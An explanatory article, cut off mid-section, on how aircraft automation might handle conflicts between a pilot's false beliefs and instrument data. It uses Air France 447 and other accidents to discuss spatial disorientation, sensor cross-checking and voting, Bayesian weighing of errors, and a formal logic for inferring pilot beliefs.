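# How automated systems should respond when a pilot's false belief conflicts with instrument data

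## What a pilot's false belief is and how it arises

Pilots act on what they believe about the aircraft, such as how fast it is going, whether its wings are level, and what the autopilot is doing. Computers in modern aircraft work out the same things from sensors. Some only display their results. Others can sound a warning, resist or limit a control input, or fly the aircraft temporarily without a request from the pilot.

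A pilot may be sure that the aircraft is climbing while the instruments show a descent. The designers of an automated system (from here on, the system) must decide in advance how it should respond to such a conflict. They cannot have it always trust the instruments, because sensors fail too. The system's estimate of the aircraft's state and the pilot's belief about that state can each differ from the true state. In the crash of Air France flight 447, both were wrong at times, and the whole sequence took less than four and a half minutes.

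### Air France 447

The flight, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French civil aviation safety investigation authority (BEA), uses the flight data and voice recorders to reconstruct what happened next. Searchers raised the recorders from the Atlantic 23 months after the accident. All times are in Universal Time.

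Just before 2:02 the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots. The one in the right seat was flying, and the one in the left seat, who had more than twice as many flying hours, was monitoring. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot and automatic thrust at 35,000 feet, along the top of a slightly turbulent cloud layer.

An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. At 2:10:05, the A330's measured speeds became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked its probes. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Within moments the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had not slowed nearly that much. The blockage also lowered the displayed altitude by about 330 feet. The flight control computers then changed their control law, the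 rule by which they turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. They switched from "normal law", which prevents the aircraft from stalling however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep and it loses lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The flying pilot said "I have the controls", countered a roll to the right with large sideways inputs, and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded briefly, twice. At 2:10:16 the monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and mentioned alternate law. The nose rose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the rate of climb reached 7,000 feet per minute. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and asked the flying pilot several times to go down. The flying pilot pushed forward enough to slow the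 climb but not to stop it. By 2:10:36 the left-hand speed display was correct again and showed 223 knots.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept making nose-up inputs. About fifteen seconds into the warning, all three displayed speeds agreed at 185 knots. The aircraft reached a maximum of about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took over the controls, but the flying pilot took them back almost at once. The captain entered the cockpit five seconds later. The aircraft was soon descending at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The measured speeds became so low that the computers rejected them, which stopped the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalled. This warning logic matters for how a system should correct a pilot's false belief.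 At 2:12:02 the flying pilot said, "I have no more displays". When he lowered the nose a little later, the speed readings became valid again and the warning resumed. The crew did not recover from the stall, and everyone aboard died. The recordings stop at 2:14:28, with the nose 16 degrees up and the aircraft descending at almost 11,000 feet per minute.

### What the crew believed

Both co-pilots correctly said aloud that they had lost their speed indications. Neither ever mentioned the stall warning or the buffet, the shaking that set in as the aircraft approached the stall. BEA concludes that the crew never understood that they were stalling. DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012) reports that Alain Bouillard, the chief investigator, said the same of the co-pilots when the report came out. But failing to believe that the aircraft is stalling is different from believing something false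 instead, and the report's analysis offers only possibilities about what false belief the crew may have held.

The best-supported interpretation is that the flying pilot thought the aircraft was going too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the long stall warning began, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the thrust levers to idle. A few seconds later he tried to extend the speedbrakes. The noise of the air and the buffet could both have suggested high speed to him, because the co-pilots' training had associated buffet with overspeed as well as with a stall, though on the A330 it occurs only on the approach to a stall. Yet he had set full thrust when the long warning started, which is odd if he believed the aircraft was too fast but fits a stall drill meant for low altitude. BEA's interpretation is that he was responding to both overspeed and a stall, with actions that worked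 against each other.

The flying pilot never said what he was aiming for, and the investigators could not determine what flight path he wanted. They also could not explain why he kept pulling back. Possible reasons include a fixation on the roll, a half-conscious attempt to make the climb he had been hoping for before the trouble began, and the attraction of the clear sky just above. They could not rule out that the pilots failed to distinguish the stall warning from the other noise, since an altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it. The investigators had to reconstruct part of what his display showed, because the recorder stored neither the airspeed on his side nor the position of the guidance bars.

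If he did distrust the warning, his reaction was a common one. The BEA compared seventeen other events in similar conditions and found that crews noticed the stall warning, but many tended to think it inconsistent with the situation. They also rarely called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. These findings are evidence against attributing the accident to two unusually weak pilots.

### Belief, knowledge and situation awareness

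A belief here is anything the pilot takes to be true of the aircraft, its surroundings or its automation, whether or not the pilot has put it into words. A false belief is one that is not true. A pilot knows something only if the belief is true and the pilot has good grounds for it. For example, a pilot in cloud who thinks the wings are level from the feel of the seat, and happens to be right, has a true belief but does not know that the wings are level. The pilot would know this after checking a working attitude indicator, the instrument that shows pitch and bank against an artificial horizon.

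A pilot may also simply be ignorant, with no view on the matter at all. The Air France record supports ignorance of the stall far better than any particular false belief. A pilot with no view may only need to be told, but one with a false belief is liable to interpret new information to fit it. For example, a pilot convinced of overspeed might dismiss a stall warning as another faulty indication.

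Human-factors researchers more often use the term "situation awareness". Mica Endsley's 1988 definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The Air France crew achieved part of the first level, since they saw that the airspeed readings had been lost. At the second level, they did not connect the lost readings with the right procedure or the warning with a stall. At the third, they did not foresee that such a steep climb would use up their speed in under a minute.

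False belief is a more useful concept than situation awareness for a system that may have to oppose a specific command. A false belief concerns one specific thing, such as whether the left wing is down, while situation awareness comes in degrees and covers the whole scene.

### Three sources of false belief

The first source of a pilot's false belief is the body. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* credits Benson with the classic definition of spatial disorientation, a "failure to correctly perceive attitude, position, and motion" of the aircraft. This failure arises largely from the inner ear. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* (Kim and Kirollos, 2026) describes its two kinds of motion sensor. The semicircular canals respond to changes in rotation, and the otolith organs respond to acceleration in a straight line.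 Neither registers steady motion, so a constant velocity feels like standing still. The otoliths also cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity. Eyesight usually compensates for both limitations on the ground, but it may not in cloud or on a dark night.

Three illusions follow from this. In the leans, the aircraft rolls too slowly for the canals to detect, so the pilot feels level with one wing low. When the pilot notices the bank and rolls briskly back to level, the canals detect that movement. The pilot then feels banked the other way, although the aircraft is level, and tends to lean over in the seat to feel upright.

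The graveyard spiral starts with a long, steady turn. As the inner ear's canals settle, the pilot gradually stops feeling the turn and the bank seems to shrink, so the pilot banks further to compensate. The nose drops and the aircraft loses height. A pilot who believes the wings are level will pull back to stop the descent, which in a steep bank mostly tightens the turn.

Strong forward acceleration, for instance during a take-off at night, creates the illusion of pitching up. Acceleration presses the pilot back into the seat, much as tilting the seat backwards would, and the otoliths give the same signal for both. The pilot feels the nose rising and pushes it down, sometimes when the aircraft is very close to the ground.

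Pilots often experience these illusions. Kim and Kirollos tabulate surveys from four air forces, in which 41% (Poland) to 92% (Britain) of respondents had experienced the leans, 32% to 48% the graveyard spiral, and 14% to 44% a false sense of pitching up. They also describe a June 2023 accident in which a Canadian military helicopter crashed into the Ottawa River during a night test flight on a training course, killing both pilots. Investigators attributed the crash to disorientation caused by an acceleration the crew had not perceived and by the conditions that night.

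A pilot can experience an illusion without holding a false belief. For example, a pilot with the leans who trusts the attitude indicator feels tilted but correctly believes that the aircraft is level. *Quantifying the Impact of Spatial Disorientation on Pilot Mental Workload* divides disorientation into the usual three types. In Type I, the pilot does not recognise the error; in Type II, the pilot recognises it and may then recover; in Type III, the pilot tries to regain orientation but fails. Only Type I clearly involves a false belief about how the aircraft is flying.

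The second source is an instrument that the pilot misreads or does not read. A common misreading is the roll-reversal error, in which the pilot mistakes the direction of bank shown on the attitude indicator and rolls further into the bank. Between 23% and 37% of respondents in the same four surveys reported it. The pilots of Air France 447 probably left a display unread. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer, disappeared when the airspeed readings failed. It later came back in a different mode, which guided towards a climb of 1,400 feet per minute instead of the cruising altitude. A line of text on the display showed the new mode, but neither pilot called it out. BEA thinks the flying pilot may have followed the bars because he believed they would hold the aircraft at its cruising level.

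Mode confusion, the third source, is a false belief about what the automation is doing or which protections are active. The monitoring pilot had read out the change to alternate law, but BEA considers it possible that the flying pilot did not understand what that meant. He may have still believed, as many Airbus pilots would under normal law, that the aircraft could not stall. If so, a stall warning would have made no sense to him. The second and third sources overlap. In the case of the flight director, an unread line of text may have caused a false belief about the automation.

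### How often disorientation contributes to accidents

Accident statistics cover spatial disorientation much better than they cover the other two sources of false belief. *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents* (Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent large count. It covers fixed-wing general aviation (roughly, civil flying outside the airlines) in the United States from 2003 to 2021, using the federal accident database. Disorientation played a part in 367 of 4,944 fatal accidents (7.4%), and 741 people died in those 367 accidents. The yearly share ranged from 3.6% in 2006 to 12.8% in 2021, with a slight upward trend. Earlier reviews by the same institute found higher shares, 15.6% for 1970–1975 and 13.2% for 1976–1992, so the longer trend is downward.

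Baumgartner and colleagues found 390 accidents involving disorientation, of which 94% were fatal, compared with 19% of all general aviation accidents. The 94% figure overstates the chance of dying once disoriented, because the database leaves out pilots who recovered in time to avoid an accident. About three quarters of the fatal cases happened in weather that required flight by instruments, and in 161 of them the pilot had flown into such weather while intending to navigate by sight.

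The 7.4% figure is probably too low because the search caught only reports containing the words "spatial disorientation", which investigators do not always use. *The Role of Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents*, a study of US accidents from 1995 to 1999, started from the concern that some crashes filed under loss of aircraft control were really cases of disorientation.

Military figures are higher and vary widely. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* attributes an estimated 20–38% of fatal military accidents worldwide to disorientation. For British military helicopters between 2000 and 2015, the workload study cited above reports 43% of all accidents, fatal or not. In the national records that Kim and Kirollos collect, the share ranges from 4% in the French Air Force (2000–2004) to 56.5% of major accidents in the Greek Air Force (1990–2005). Differences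 in investigators' judgments probably explain this range better than differences between French and Greek pilots. *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* notes that investigators often have to infer disorientation from circumstantial evidence such as the weather and the manoeuvre, and that their own leanings can affect the verdict. For commercial aviation, Kim and Kirollos cite a Flight Safety Foundation estimate of 10% of accidents.

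None of these numbers measures false belief itself. A count of disorientation accidents would miss the Air France accident, because BEA does not list spatial disorientation among its causes.

### Four cases

The pilot and the system can each be right or wrong, so there are four cases. The last column of the table gives what someone who knew the aircraft's true state would prescribe.

| Pilot's belief | System's estimate | Example | Proper response |
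|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Pilot and attitude indicator agree that the wings are level, and they are | Leave the pilot's command alone |
| Wrong | Right | A pilot in a graveyard spiral feels level while a working attitude indicator shows a steep bank | Correct the belief; if there is no time for that, resist the command or take over |
| Right | Wrong | Iced probes give 60 knots, and the pilot rightly thinks the speed has hardly changed | Defer to the pilot and mark the data as doubtful; opposing the command would be a wrong intervention |
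| Wrong | Wrong | Iced probes give 60 knots, and the pilot believes them and dives to regain speed | Do not act on the estimate; tell the pilot that the data are unreliable and fall back on what does not depend on them, such as known settings of pitch and thrust |

Unlike the onlooker, the system has no access to the true state, only to its sensors. Comparing several sensors helps when one fails alone. It helps much less when one event makes several wrong together (a common-cause failure), as ice did to the A330's probes.

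The system also has no access to the pilot's belief. It receives stick movements and switch positions. *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* notes that in accidents generally, the last control input is visible, but the failure behind it is an internal sense of orientation that was already wrong. One input can also fit several beliefs. A pull on the stick over the Atlantic might have come from a fear of overspeed, from trust in the flight director or from a wish to regain the 330 feet that the altimeter had apparently lost. BEA had 1,300 recorded parameters, two hours of cockpit sound and a working group on human factors, and it could not determine which. Logicians have since tried to infer the pilots' beliefs from their inputs, which an onboard system would have to do within seconds.

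The system can only check whether the pilot's command fits its own estimate. If the command reveals the pilot's belief and the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the aircraft is stalling, a mismatch means that either the pilot or the system is wrong, but it doesn't show which. The system therefore can't distinguish the second and third rows of the table, which call for opposite responses. A match doesn't prove safety either, because the pilot and the system can both be wrong, as in the fourth row.

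An aircraft's systems can also give correct information about one thing and wrong information about another at the same moment. When the long stall warning began at 2:10:51, the A330's computers had correctly detected the approaching stall, but the flying pilot's display still showed the wrong airspeed.

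## Checking whether the instruments can be trusted

Before the system treats a pilot as mistaken, it has to check its own data by comparing readings that should agree, either because several sensors measure the same quantity or because the physics of flight relates one quantity to another.

The residual is the difference between a reading and the value expected from other data. If the left airspeed display shows 270 knots and the right one shows 265, the residual is 5 knots. Small residuals are normal because no two sensors sit in exactly the same airflow. Designers therefore set an alarm threshold, and often require the residual to stay above it for a set time. Lowering the threshold catches smaller faults but lets gusts set off more false alarms.

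### Comparing two sources

A system that relies on a single sensor can't check its reading against another, which was a weakness of the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. With two sensors, a large difference between the readings shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one.

*Accident in Oajevágge, Norrbotten County, Sweden on 8 January 2016* (SHK, 2016), the Swedish investigators' report, describes such a disagreement on West Air Sweden flight 294, a CRJ200 carrying cargo from Oslo to Tromsø. The aircraft was at 33,000 feet on a moonless night when one of its inertial reference units, which sense attitude and motion, malfunctioned. The captain's display suddenly showed the nose rising very fast. The captain, who was flying, trimmed the nose down, and the aircraft went into a dive. It hit the ground 80 seconds after it began to lose height, killing both pilots.

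When the fault began, the co-pilot's display and the standby horizon still showed the correct pitch of about 1 degree, according to *CRJ2, en-route, northern Sweden, 2016*. The aircraft also had a comparator that raised a caution when the two main displays differed by more than 4 degrees, the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation reports. But in unusual attitudes the display software removed some symbols, including this caution, to reduce clutter. A false reading of extreme pitch could therefore remove the warning that the displays disagreed. Thirteen seconds into the event, the two main displays showed red arrows pointing in opposite directions, with no caution about the disagreement.

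A majority vote would have caught this fault, because two of the aircraft's three independent attitude indicators were right. A check against the aircraft's motion would also have caught it, because an airliner cannot pitch up steeply in the cruise without its load, height or speed changing.

Comparing two readings doesn't help if both come from the same source. Copa Airlines flight 201, a Boeing 737-200 flying from Panama City to Cali, crashed on the night of 6 June 1992, killing all 47 people aboard. The first official cause listed in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-204 Advanced HP-1205CMP, Saturday 6 June 1992* is that the crew followed false information from an attitude indicator that worked intermittently. Two gyroscopes normally fed the two pilots' displays. An intermittent short circuit in the part of one gyroscope that transmits bank could make its display freeze.

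In *1992 crash of Copa Airlines 737 in South America in storm encounter*, pilots' forum contributor IGh (2012) quotes the conclusions of Panama's investigators in Spanish. The investigators found the gyroscope switch set to "both on VG-1", which fed both displays from the faulty gyroscope and cut off the working one. On some of the airline's other aircraft, a similar selection would have brought in an auxiliary gyroscope, and the crew had trained in a simulator with a different cockpit layout.

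After that, a comparator between the two main displays would have found almost no difference, however wrong both were. The standby indicator was probably working, and comparing it with the main displays would have exposed the fault. Checking the displays against the rate of turn would also have exposed it. At 400 knots, a steady turn of one degree per second takes about 20 degrees of bank, so a display frozen at wings level would be off by about 20 degrees.

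According to Aviation Safety Network's summary, the pilots were unaware of the failure, but the conclusions that IGh quotes state that they detected an intermittent error and moved the switch, most probably in flight. The position of the switch fits the second account better.

### Voting among three

With three sensors, a computer can use the median, which is the middle value. If three probes give 270, 268 and 60 knots, the median is 268, so the outlying 60 does not distort the result. The computer can also check how far each sensor is from the median and stop using one that stays too far from it.

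The flight control computers of the Airbus A330 worked this way for most quantities, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on Qantas flight 72. Angle of attack was an exception. The A330 measures it with small vanes that align with the airflow, one on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount, so the median may be wrong too.

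Airbus therefore had the computers average vane 1, on the left, and vane 2, on the right, and use the median only as a check. If either vane differed too much from the median, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that vane's data source for the rest of the flight, without alerting the crew. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted one new average without comparing it with the median or limiting how much it could change.

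On 7 October 2008, the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data inertial reference units, which process raw sensor readings for the rest of the aircraft, began sending brief wrong values, or spikes. The faulty unit was probably labelling the value of one quantity as another, and it marked the wrong air data as valid. A first spike in the reading from vane 1 started the 1.2-second hold but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. A second spike was present just as the hold ended, so the computers averaged its 50.6 degrees with the correct 2.3 degrees from vane 2. The result was about 26 degrees, far above the angle at which the stall protection acts.

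On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, the flight control computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch. The drop threw almost everyone not strapped in to the ceiling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counted injuries to nine of the 12 crew and to 110 or more of the 303 passengers.

A plain median would have caught the fault, since the other two vanes were still giving good readings. Repeating the comparison when the hold ended would also have caught it. Airbus had replaced the median to guard against two vanes being wrong at once, but the new method let through bad data from a single source.

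Duplicating the computers did not help either. Each primary computer had two channels that made the same calculations, and a mismatch between them soon ended the first computer's control of the elevators. Its replacement used the same algorithm and commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes later.

The certification rules allow a failure like this if it is rare enough. The ATSB classed the effect as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", and knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours. The design was therefore within the permitted range, although it had produced a wrong intervention that injured 119 people.

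### Several sensors wrong together

Voting depends on sensors failing separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three airspeed probes fails in an icing encounter with probability p = 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. Now add a common-cause failure, such as a mass of ice crystals that overwhelms the probe heaters and blocks all three, with probability 0.0001. This is about 33 times likelier than two or more independent failures, so it makes up nearly all of the risk that the majority is wrong. Making the probes more reliable one by one barely changes the total. Halving p cuts the independent part to less than one in a million, but the common cause still blocks all the probes once in ten thousand encounters. Adding a fourth and fifth probe of the same design doesn't help for the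 same reason.

If two of three sensors fail independently, they tend to give different wrong readings, and a computer can recognise that all three disagree. But a common cause can make two sensors give nearly the same wrong reading, so that they form a majority and the correct sensor looks faulty.

This happened on 5 November 2014 to a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people aboard, according to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). About eight minutes after take-off, at an outside temperature of −35°C, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes froze at about 4.5 degrees. The reading did no harm at first. But the A321's stall protection engages at a smaller angle as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound, and that threshold eventually fell to 4.2 degrees.

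Near 31,000 feet the co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed scale and disconnected the autopilot. The protection engaged at once and lowered the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three quarters of the way back, yet the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet. The computers had rejected the third vane, the only one working, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

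The captain then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew switched off the third unit, which changed nothing because the computers were already ignoring it. Technicians on the ground, who had received the three angle-of-attack values by data link, eventually suggested that the first two were frozen. Nearly an hour after the upset, the crew switched off the second unit, which removed the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

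When Airbus developed the A330, it foresaw that two wrong vanes could outweigh a correct one. The ATSB reports that the company considered simultaneous failures of this kind "extremely improbable", a certification term for less than once in a billion flight hours. Yet they have occurred on aircraft other than the A321. According to an article by the Flight Safety Foundation, rinsing water entered two vanes of an A320 in 2008 and froze in flight three days later. Two years before the Lufthansa incident, the European aviation regulator, EASA (2012), described an A330 whose angle-of-attack sensors had all jammed during a single climb. EASA suspected that plates fitted to the sensors had contributed.

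### Checking readings against the physics of flight

If a common cause can corrupt every sensor of one type, the system needs evidence from sensors of another type. Airspeed, for example, can be worked out without the Pitot probes. The lift that the wings produce depends on speed and angle of attack, and in steady level flight it equals the aircraft's weight. Solving for speed gives

V = √(2nW / (ρ S C))

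where W is the weight, n is lift divided by weight (1 in steady level flight), ρ is the density of the air and S is the wing area. C is the lift coefficient, which the system looks up from the angle of attack.

Suppose an airliner weighs 2 million newtons (about 204 tonnes) and has 360 square metres of wing. At 35,000 feet, the air density is about 0.38 kilograms per cubic metre. If the angle of attack corresponds to a lift coefficient of 0.5, the formula gives a true airspeed of 242 metres per second, or 470 knots. At that height, true airspeed is much higher than the indicated airspeed on the display. With an alarm threshold of 30 knots, a true airspeed of 460 knots calculated from the probes gives a residual of 10 knots and no alarm, while 300 knots gives a residual of 170 knots and sets off the alarm.

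The threshold in this example could not be much lower, because a 10% error in the lift coefficient shifts the computed speed by about 5%, or 24 knots, and errors in the weight add to that. Large faults are still easy to catch. The left display on Air France 447 showed the speed falling from 275 knots to 60. At 60 knots, the wings would have needed 21 times their previous lift coefficient to hold the aircraft up.

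An alarm from this check means only that at least one input is wrong. A frozen vane can trigger it as easily as a blocked probe, and icing may affect both. The system can then test the vanes against an angle of attack calculated without their data. When the wings are roughly level and there is no strong vertical wind, the angle of attack is the pitch angle minus the flight path angle.

This relation would have revealed that the vanes on the Lufthansa A321 were frozen. When the captain took over, the nose was 3.5 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft was descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. At a true airspeed of roughly 430 knots, its path sloped down at about 5.3 degrees, so the real angle of attack was just under 2 degrees. The two frozen vanes still gave about 4.5 degrees. An even simpler check would have been to look for readings that never change. The two vanes gave constant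 readings for about an hour and a half, through a climb, a dive and changes of speed, which no working vane would do.

The crew made one physical check themselves, comparing the displayed airspeed with the handbook's values for their pitch and engine power. According to BFU, this satisfied them that the speed was correct. The check could not identify the vanes as the source of the trouble, and the handbook had no procedure for the situation.

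### How the checks have changed

Airbus redesigned the A330's angle-of-attack algorithm after Qantas 72. After the Lufthansa incident, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three air data units if frozen vanes set off the protection, and EASA made the procedure mandatory within five weeks. This gave crews a quick way to disable a protection acting on bad data, but they still had to diagnose the fault themselves.

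Regulators have also required better automatic checks. The FAA ordered new flight computer software for the A320 family with enhanced monitoring to detect blocked vanes, including several blocked at once. After reports of multiple blockages, the FAA required another upgrade. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, EASA found that the A330's enhanced monitoring had also failed to detect some blockages, and Airbus improved that software again.

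The display logic that hid the caution on West Air Sweden 294 no longer meets European guidance. EASA's *Reply to Safety Recommendation SWED-2016-005* cites a new provision that decluttering should not remove comparison alerts while the display still shows the reading concerned. A few older Dassault Falcon jets have similar displays. EASA accepted that modifying them would be impractical, so Dassault was to inform their operators instead.

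A recent fault arose in a computer that processes the data. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) describes an A320 that briefly pitched down without a command while the autopilot remained engaged. Airbus found that one combination of flight computer hardware and software was vulnerable to solar flares, and that in the worst case the resulting elevator movement could overstress the aircraft. Comparing sensors cannot detect such a fault, because every sensor may be right. Detecting it requires comparing separate computations, such as those of the two channels in each A330 computer. EASA issued an emergency directive for the A320 family on 28 November 2025, the same day as the Airbus notice, and has since proposed a replacement (EASA, 2026).

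### Weighing pilot error against instrument error

However good these checks are, they leave some uncertainty. Bayes' rule describes how the system should combine them with what it knew beforehand. In the form that uses odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds here are the probability that the pilot is wrong and the instruments are right, divided by the probability of the reverse. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the pilot is wrong, divided by its probability if the instruments are wrong.

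Suppose that, in the example of three probes in icing, a pilot forms a false belief about airspeed in one encounter in a thousand, and that either kind of error always produces a conflict between the pilot's command and the system's estimate. The conflict then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds that the pilot is the one in error depend only on how common each error is. If the designer assumes that the probes fail independently, the probability that most of them are wrong is 0.000003, and the odds are 0.001 to 0.000003, or about 333 to 1. Adding the common cause raises that probability to about 0.000103 and lowers the odds to less than 10 to 1.

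A physical check can then greatly raise or lower the odds that the probes are right. Suppose the comparison of airspeed with lift raises an alarm in 90% of cases where most of the probes are wrong and in 1% of cases where they are right. An alarm then divides those odds by 90 (a likelihood ratio of 0.01/0.9), and silence multiplies them by about 10 (0.99/0.1).

| What the system takes into account | Odds, pilot wrong to instruments wrong | Probability that the instruments are wrong |
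|---|---|---|
| Conflict, assuming independent failures | 333 to 1 | 0.3% |
| Conflict, with the common cause included | 9.7 to 1 | 9% |
| The same, and the physical check raises an alarm | 1 to 9.3 | 90% |
| The same, and the physical check stays silent | 96 to 1 | 1% |

Even after the alarm, a system built on the assumption of independence would calculate odds of nearly 4 to 1 that the pilot was mistaken, when the correct odds are 9 to 1 that the pilot was right.

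The odds also depend on conditions that the system can measure. In warm, dry air, ice is not a plausible common cause of sensor failure, so a conflict is more likely to come from pilot error. The odds depend on how much pilots trust their displays as well. If half of all pilots believed a wrong airspeed on the display, those cases would produce no conflict, and the odds that a conflict came from pilot error would be about 19 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

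The least certain input is the rate of one false belief per thousand encounters, which cannot be derived from accident statistics. If the true rate were one in ten thousand, the conflict alone would make a false belief and an instrument fault about equally likely. The rate is also an average over all pilots, so it doesn't reflect what this pilot has just said, done or felt.

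## Inferring a false belief from what the pilot does

A pilot's command is evidence about that pilot's beliefs. A pilot who pushes the nose down presumably thinks this is safe, and probably also thinks that the nose is too high or the speed too low. Belief inference can work backwards from commands in this way, and can also draw on the pilot's gaze, speech and felt motion. Methods that start from commands all assume that people's actions make some sense given what they believe and want. They differ in how strictly they apply this assumption and in how they handle a command that several beliefs would explain.

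### A logic of safe action

*Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach, 2018) developed Dynamic Agent Safety Logic so that a flight computer could infer from an unsafe command what information the pilot is missing. It adds operators for knowing, believing and acting to ordinary logic. Its predecessor, from the University of Missouri thesis *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, covered knowledge, belief and safety but not how actions change a situation.

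In the logic's notation, K s means that the pilot knows that s is true, and B s means that the pilot believes it. A pilot believes s if s is true in every situation that he considers possible. For example, he believes that the wings are level if he has ruled out every situation in which one of them is low. Four of the axioms matter most here:

- A pilot can know only what is true, but can believe something false.
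- A pilot's beliefs do not contradict each other.
- A pilot who knows something also believes it.
- A pilot who believes something also believes that he knows it.

Each action has a precondition, which makes it possible, and a safety precondition, which makes it safe. A pilot can pull back hard whenever the stick works, but this is safe only if, for instance, the aircraft is flying fast enough. A further axiom is that a pilot performs an action only if he believes he is performing it safely.

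Now suppose that a pilot performs an action whose safety precondition, s, is false. Four conclusions follow (¬ means "not"):

1. B s. The pilot believes s, because otherwise he would not have acted.
2. ¬K s. He does not know s, because s is false.
3. B K s. He believes that he knows s, because he believes s.
4. ¬K ¬K s. He does not know that he does not know s. Knowing it would mean believing it, which would contradict his belief that he does know s.

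The pilot therefore lacks some safety-critical knowledge and is unaware that he lacks it. Only the first of the four conclusions depends on what he did, since the other three would follow from any false belief, however the system had detected it. The inference from behaviour therefore depends entirely on the axiom about acting safely.

Many logics of knowledge include another axiom, under which a person who does not know something always knows that he does not know it. Ahrenbach had to leave it out because the logic could not then describe a mistaken pilot. By the reasoning in steps 3 and 4, a pilot who believes s does not know that he does not know s. With the axiom, it would follow that he knows s, so everything he believed would be true.

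The derivation also shows that a pilot would not perform the action if he knew that s was false, or even if he knew only that he did not know whether s was true. A system would have to restore one of these two kinds of awareness, and the second is easier to restore when the system's own data are in doubt. While ice blocked the probes of Air France 447, the computers could not have given the crew the true airspeed. But they had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, and they could have displayed a message about the inconsistency but did not.

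### The nose-up command of Air France 447

To apply the logic to the accident, Ahrenbach first turned continuous readings into separate categories. One symbol might stand for a nose-up angle of 0 to 10 degrees and another for 11 to 20 degrees. The situation just after the autopilot disconnected then becomes a short list: the aircraft is in alternate law, the left and standby displays show a very low speed, and the right display shows cruising speed. The right display's reading is an assumption, because no recording of it exists.

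The pilot commanded a hard nose-up. Ahrenbach treats this command as safe only if the aircraft is in normal law and all three displays show cruising speed. This condition was not met, so the command was unsafe. By the axiom about acting safely, the pilot believed that the condition was met. He therefore did not know whether it was met, and did not know that he lacked this knowledge.

Ahrenbach proved this result, and the general rule behind it, with Coq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report by Honeywell and SRI International for NASA, restated the predecessor's axioms in another such program. These programs can verify that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that pilots behave as the axioms require.

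The cockpit recording gives a reason to doubt that this pilot held the belief attributed to him. That supposed belief has several parts, and believing all of it means believing each part, so under the logic he must also believe that all three displays showed cruising speed. Yet he said within seconds that the crew did not have a good display of speed, and he kept making nose-up inputs. Either he acted without believing that the safety precondition was met, or Ahrenbach's precondition does not describe what the pilot considered safe.

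One could keep the part about normal law and drop the part about the displays. Ahrenbach emphasizes the former, calling a mistaken belief that the aircraft was in normal law "the only explanation" for the aggressive nose-up commands. The accident investigators raised such a belief only as a possibility, mainly to explain the pilot's response to the stall warning.

The investigators had other explanations for the first pull. The nose had dropped by about 2 degrees in turbulence just before the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot may have been responding to that. His display also showed a descent of about 600 feet per minute, so he may have wanted to regain the height he had apparently lost. The investigators attributed the excessive size of the input to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The cockpit's message display may also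 have influenced him, because it showed a maximum speed but no minimum. A crew could conclude that the main danger was flying too fast, and raise the nose to slow down.

Possible explanations for why the pilot kept pulling include mental overload and turbulence that may have altered his sense of how the aircraft was responding. A belief that the aircraft was in normal law would be compatible with all of these, because it could explain why he thought pulling was safe but not why he wanted the nose up.

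Ahrenbach applied the same derivation to two other accidents. For Copa 201, Ahrenbach inferred that the captain believed the standby attitude indicator agreed with his own faulty display. The other accident was Asiana Airlines flight 214, which hit an embankment short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, killing three passengers. By Ahrenbach's account, the captain reduced thrust without realising that this turned off an autothrottle protection.

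### Slips, startle and deliberate risks

The axiom about acting safely is a weak assumption of rationality. A pilot can satisfy it while being badly mistaken about the aircraft, as long as he does not knowingly do something unsafe. Even so, pilots can violate it in several ways.

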